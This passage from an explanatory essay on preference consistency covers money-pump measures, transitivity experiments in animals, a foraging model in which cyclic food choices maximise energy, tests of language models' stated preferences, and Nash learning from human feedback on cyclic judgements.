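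Lanier and colleagues prefer to measure the most that a trader could gain from the whole record. Their measure is always at least as large as the 2011 index, and it can be positive for a shopper whose preferences contain no cycle. Suppose bread costs $1 a loaf in week 1 and $2 in week 2. The shopper has only a dollar in week 1 and buys one loaf, then gets paid and buys two loaves in week 2, spending $5 in total. Buying two loaves first and one later would have cost $4, so a trader could have gained $1. But this shopper just likes bread and was short of money in week 1. The 2011 index is zero here because it counts only purchases that contradict each other.

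Even a positive 2011 index doesn't prove that a shopper was irrational. The shopper with the two baskets may have had guests in week 1 who loved cheese, so the baskets were worth different amounts each week. The index also measures what a well-informed trader could have taken rather than actual losses. If most of the possible gains are small, there is little reason to expect traders to look for them or shoppers to change their habits because of them.

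### Fish, flies and worms

Animals seem to have transitive preferences most of the time. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, though it relies on the analysis by Regenwetter and colleagues. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports that 36 of 40 female fish had transitive preferences among three males, judging by how long they spent in front of each. A fish that chose at random would be transitive three quarters of the time, but the chance that at least 36 of 40 such fish would be transitive is less than 2 percent.

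Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) provide stronger evidence in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*. They found that male fruit flies ranked females from ten inbred strains in a single order and had more offspring as a result. The males probably benefited from choosing fertile mates rather than from being consistent, since a male that always preferred the least fertile strain would be just as consistent but would have fewer offspring.

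Nematode worms can have cyclic preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, they preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle wasn't due to different worms having different rankings. The researchers had adjusted the doses until the cycle appeared reliably, much as Tversky had to space his gambles carefully. But in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, the same species chose between foods as if it were maximising a utility function. A cycle that appears only at particular doses of three smells may do a worm very little harm in the soil.

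Consistency may also depend on how much the choice matters. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry, and one monkey, Ada, made cyclic choices when she was full. This fits the prediction that animals choose more consistently when mistakes harm them more, but a full monkey may also just not care which food it gets.

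### How a sensible forager can choose in a circle

Sometimes an animal does better by choosing in a circle. In 2007 the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer described a model in which the policy that maximises an animal's fitness produces intransitive choices between foods. Such results may arise partly because an animal's needs change as it eats. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that the value of food depends on the animal's state as well as on the food. But in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) get intransitive choices without any change in the animal's state. Their model animal gains as much energy as it can over the long run.

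A simple example shows how this is possible. A bird wants as much energy as it can get in the next ten minutes. It sometimes finds two special foods at once. When it isn't eating either, it gets one unit of energy a minute from seeds.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 5 | 3 |

1. If the bird finds A and B, it can eat only one of them before the other disappears. Eating A and then seeds gives it 9 + 5 = 14 units, and eating B and then seeds gives it 4 + 8 = 12, so it chooses A.
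2. If it finds B and C, it can eat B in two minutes and then eat C, for a total of 4 + 11 + 3 = 18. If it starts with C, B will be gone and it will get only 11 + 5 = 16. So it chooses B.
3. If it finds C and A, it again gets only one of them. C gives it 16 units and A gives it 14, so it chooses C.

Someone who recorded only the first food the bird ate would find that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the bird ranks ten-minute plans by their energy totals of 18, 16, 14 and 12 units, so its preferences over plans are acyclic. The cycle appears only in the record of which food it eats first. The observer could predict every choice from the energy totals and the table, but no ranking of the three foods would predict all of them. A bird that followed such a ranking and always took C before B would lose two units of energy whenever it found both, so natural selection could favour the bird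 whose food choices are cyclic.

The bird wouldn't fall for a money pump that used vouchers for one food each. With a voucher for B, it couldn't eat C afterward, so it would rank C above A and A above B. It eats B first in the second case because it wants both foods, just as someone with a toothache goes to the dentist because they want to be healthy at home. This suggests that researchers who find circular choices should ask what the animal expects to happen next before concluding that its preferences are cyclic.

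University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the same idea to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. House A would earn $30,000 in three months, and house B would earn $50,000 in six. With no other projects available, the developer should buy B. But if house C will come up for sale in three months and also earn $30,000 in three months, buying A and then C earns $60,000 in the six months B would take. The developer should then choose A over B, even though they value money the same way as before.

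### What language models say they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions without tiring it or waiting a week between sessions. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, repeating each question and swapping the order of the options. They then looked for preference cycles among groups of three outcomes.

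The share of groups with a cycle fell as models became more capable, and in the largest models it was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicted how often a model would choose x over y from the formula

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the average utilities differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time. The formula predicted larger models' answers more accurately. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

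This is good evidence that a ranking can usefully describe what these models say. It is weaker evidence about what they would do, because no model received what it chose or lost anything by its answer. It also doesn't show that exploitation made the larger models more orderly. The researchers suspect that larger models' utilities resemble each other because the models were trained on much the same text, and such training could also make their answers more orderly.

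Some models also kept choosing the answer labelled "A" whichever outcome it described. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. The utilities they fitted matched the answers much better when they counted such cases as ties. But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way, and one would have to offer it sourings to tell the difference.

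### Making the options better step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, use a similar idea to test whether models' preferences are as coherent as they seem. They turned outcomes from the 2025 study into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder about an endangered species, for instance, might run from near extinction to full recovery. They had models compare every version on 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one.

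Across 16 model versions, this held for only 59.5 percent of the comparisons between a whole ladder and another outcome. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97 percent of the time. A model might therefore prefer version 5 to version 4, version 4 to some other outcome, and that outcome to version 5, which is a cycle that a trader could exploit.

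The table shows how often some of the models passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence didn't consistently increase with model size in these results. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. With reasoning, models passed 89 percent of the time on the subject of life and species but only 39 percent on personal freedom.

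The largest models could have few cycles in the first study and still often fail the second, because a dip at any of a ladder's six steps counts as a failure. A 40 percent failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 40 percent of the models' preferences are cyclic. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a model that dipped at only about 8 percent of steps would pass 59.5 percent of the time. Some dips may also be changes from a clear preference to a tie. If a model prefers version 5 to version 4 and version 4 to another outcome, but is indifferent between version 5 and that outcome, it violates transitivity but not acyclicity.

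The ladders could also have favoured some models, since Opus 4.6 wrote them and had the highest score. Ajayi and colleagues had people review the ladders and a different model check them, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

### Testing and penalising inconsistency

In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues constructed money pumps against language models in 2025, as well as bets that the models were sure to lose. He also reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory in 2026, but fewer when models did more reasoning. These findings show that a trader could exploit some models, but not that the models' developers or users have lost much money.

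Andrews proposes using such tests in training. A developer could give a model many made-up budgets, record what it buys at different prices, and penalise purchases that contradict each other. The developer wouldn't need to know which purchases are good. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function could explain a set of purchases exactly when they contain no contradictory cycles.

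The shopper with the bread and cheese spent $5 each week and turned down a basket that cost $4. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as a real alternative only when it costs less than 80 percent of what the shopper spent. The shopper's score is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But each of their questions involved only two goods, and Andrews notes that harder tests with more goods could reveal more contradictions.

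Andrews's paper proposes the method but doesn't test it on a model. If the method works, it will give developers another way to remove cycles through training, without an exploiter. But passing the test would be weak evidence that a model's goals are good. A model that spent its whole budget on bread every time would get a perfect score, because a utility function that counts only bread explains all its purchases. Andrews stresses that developers would still need other ways to judge a model's goals.

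It is also unclear whether a model's preferences should be consistent across all its roles. Andrews recommends testing a model in one role at a time, such as a weather forecaster or a household shopper, since there may be no reason for its answers in different roles to agree. A model could then pass every test and still have cyclic preferences that appear only when it switches roles.

### Training on judgements that form a cycle

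Developers often train language models on human judgements about which of two replies is better. When these judgements come from many people, they can form a cycle. For example, 80 percent of people might prefer reply A to reply B, while 60 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer C to A.

Developers usually turn such judgements into a single score for each reply. If each pair is compared equally often, A gets the highest score, because it wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while C wins 50 percent and B wins 40 percent. The language model then learns to give reply A every time, although most people prefer C to A.

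Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids giving each reply a score of its own. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The developers train a model to predict how likely a person is to prefer one reply to another.
2. They treat the choice of replies as a game between two players, each of which wins if people prefer its reply to the other's.
3. They train the language model towards an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing how often it gives each reply.

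In the example, the equilibrium is to give A and B 20 percent of the time each and C 60 percent of the time. Against someone who always gives A, this mixture wins

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5

or half the time, counting a tie as half a win. It also wins half the time against B and against C. A model that always gave A would win only 40 percent of the time against C. The mixture is the same kind of unbeaten lottery that the dean's candidate could use to choose among contracts. In practice, developers also keep the model close to how it behaved before this training, so it won't learn exactly these proportions.

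With this method, a system can learn from cyclic judgements without first turning them into a ranking. This doesn't mean the trained system has cyclic preferences itself, because it has learned how often to give each reply rather than which of two replies to prefer. The cycle among the people who made the judgements also remains, so whichever reply the system gives, most of them would still rather have another.
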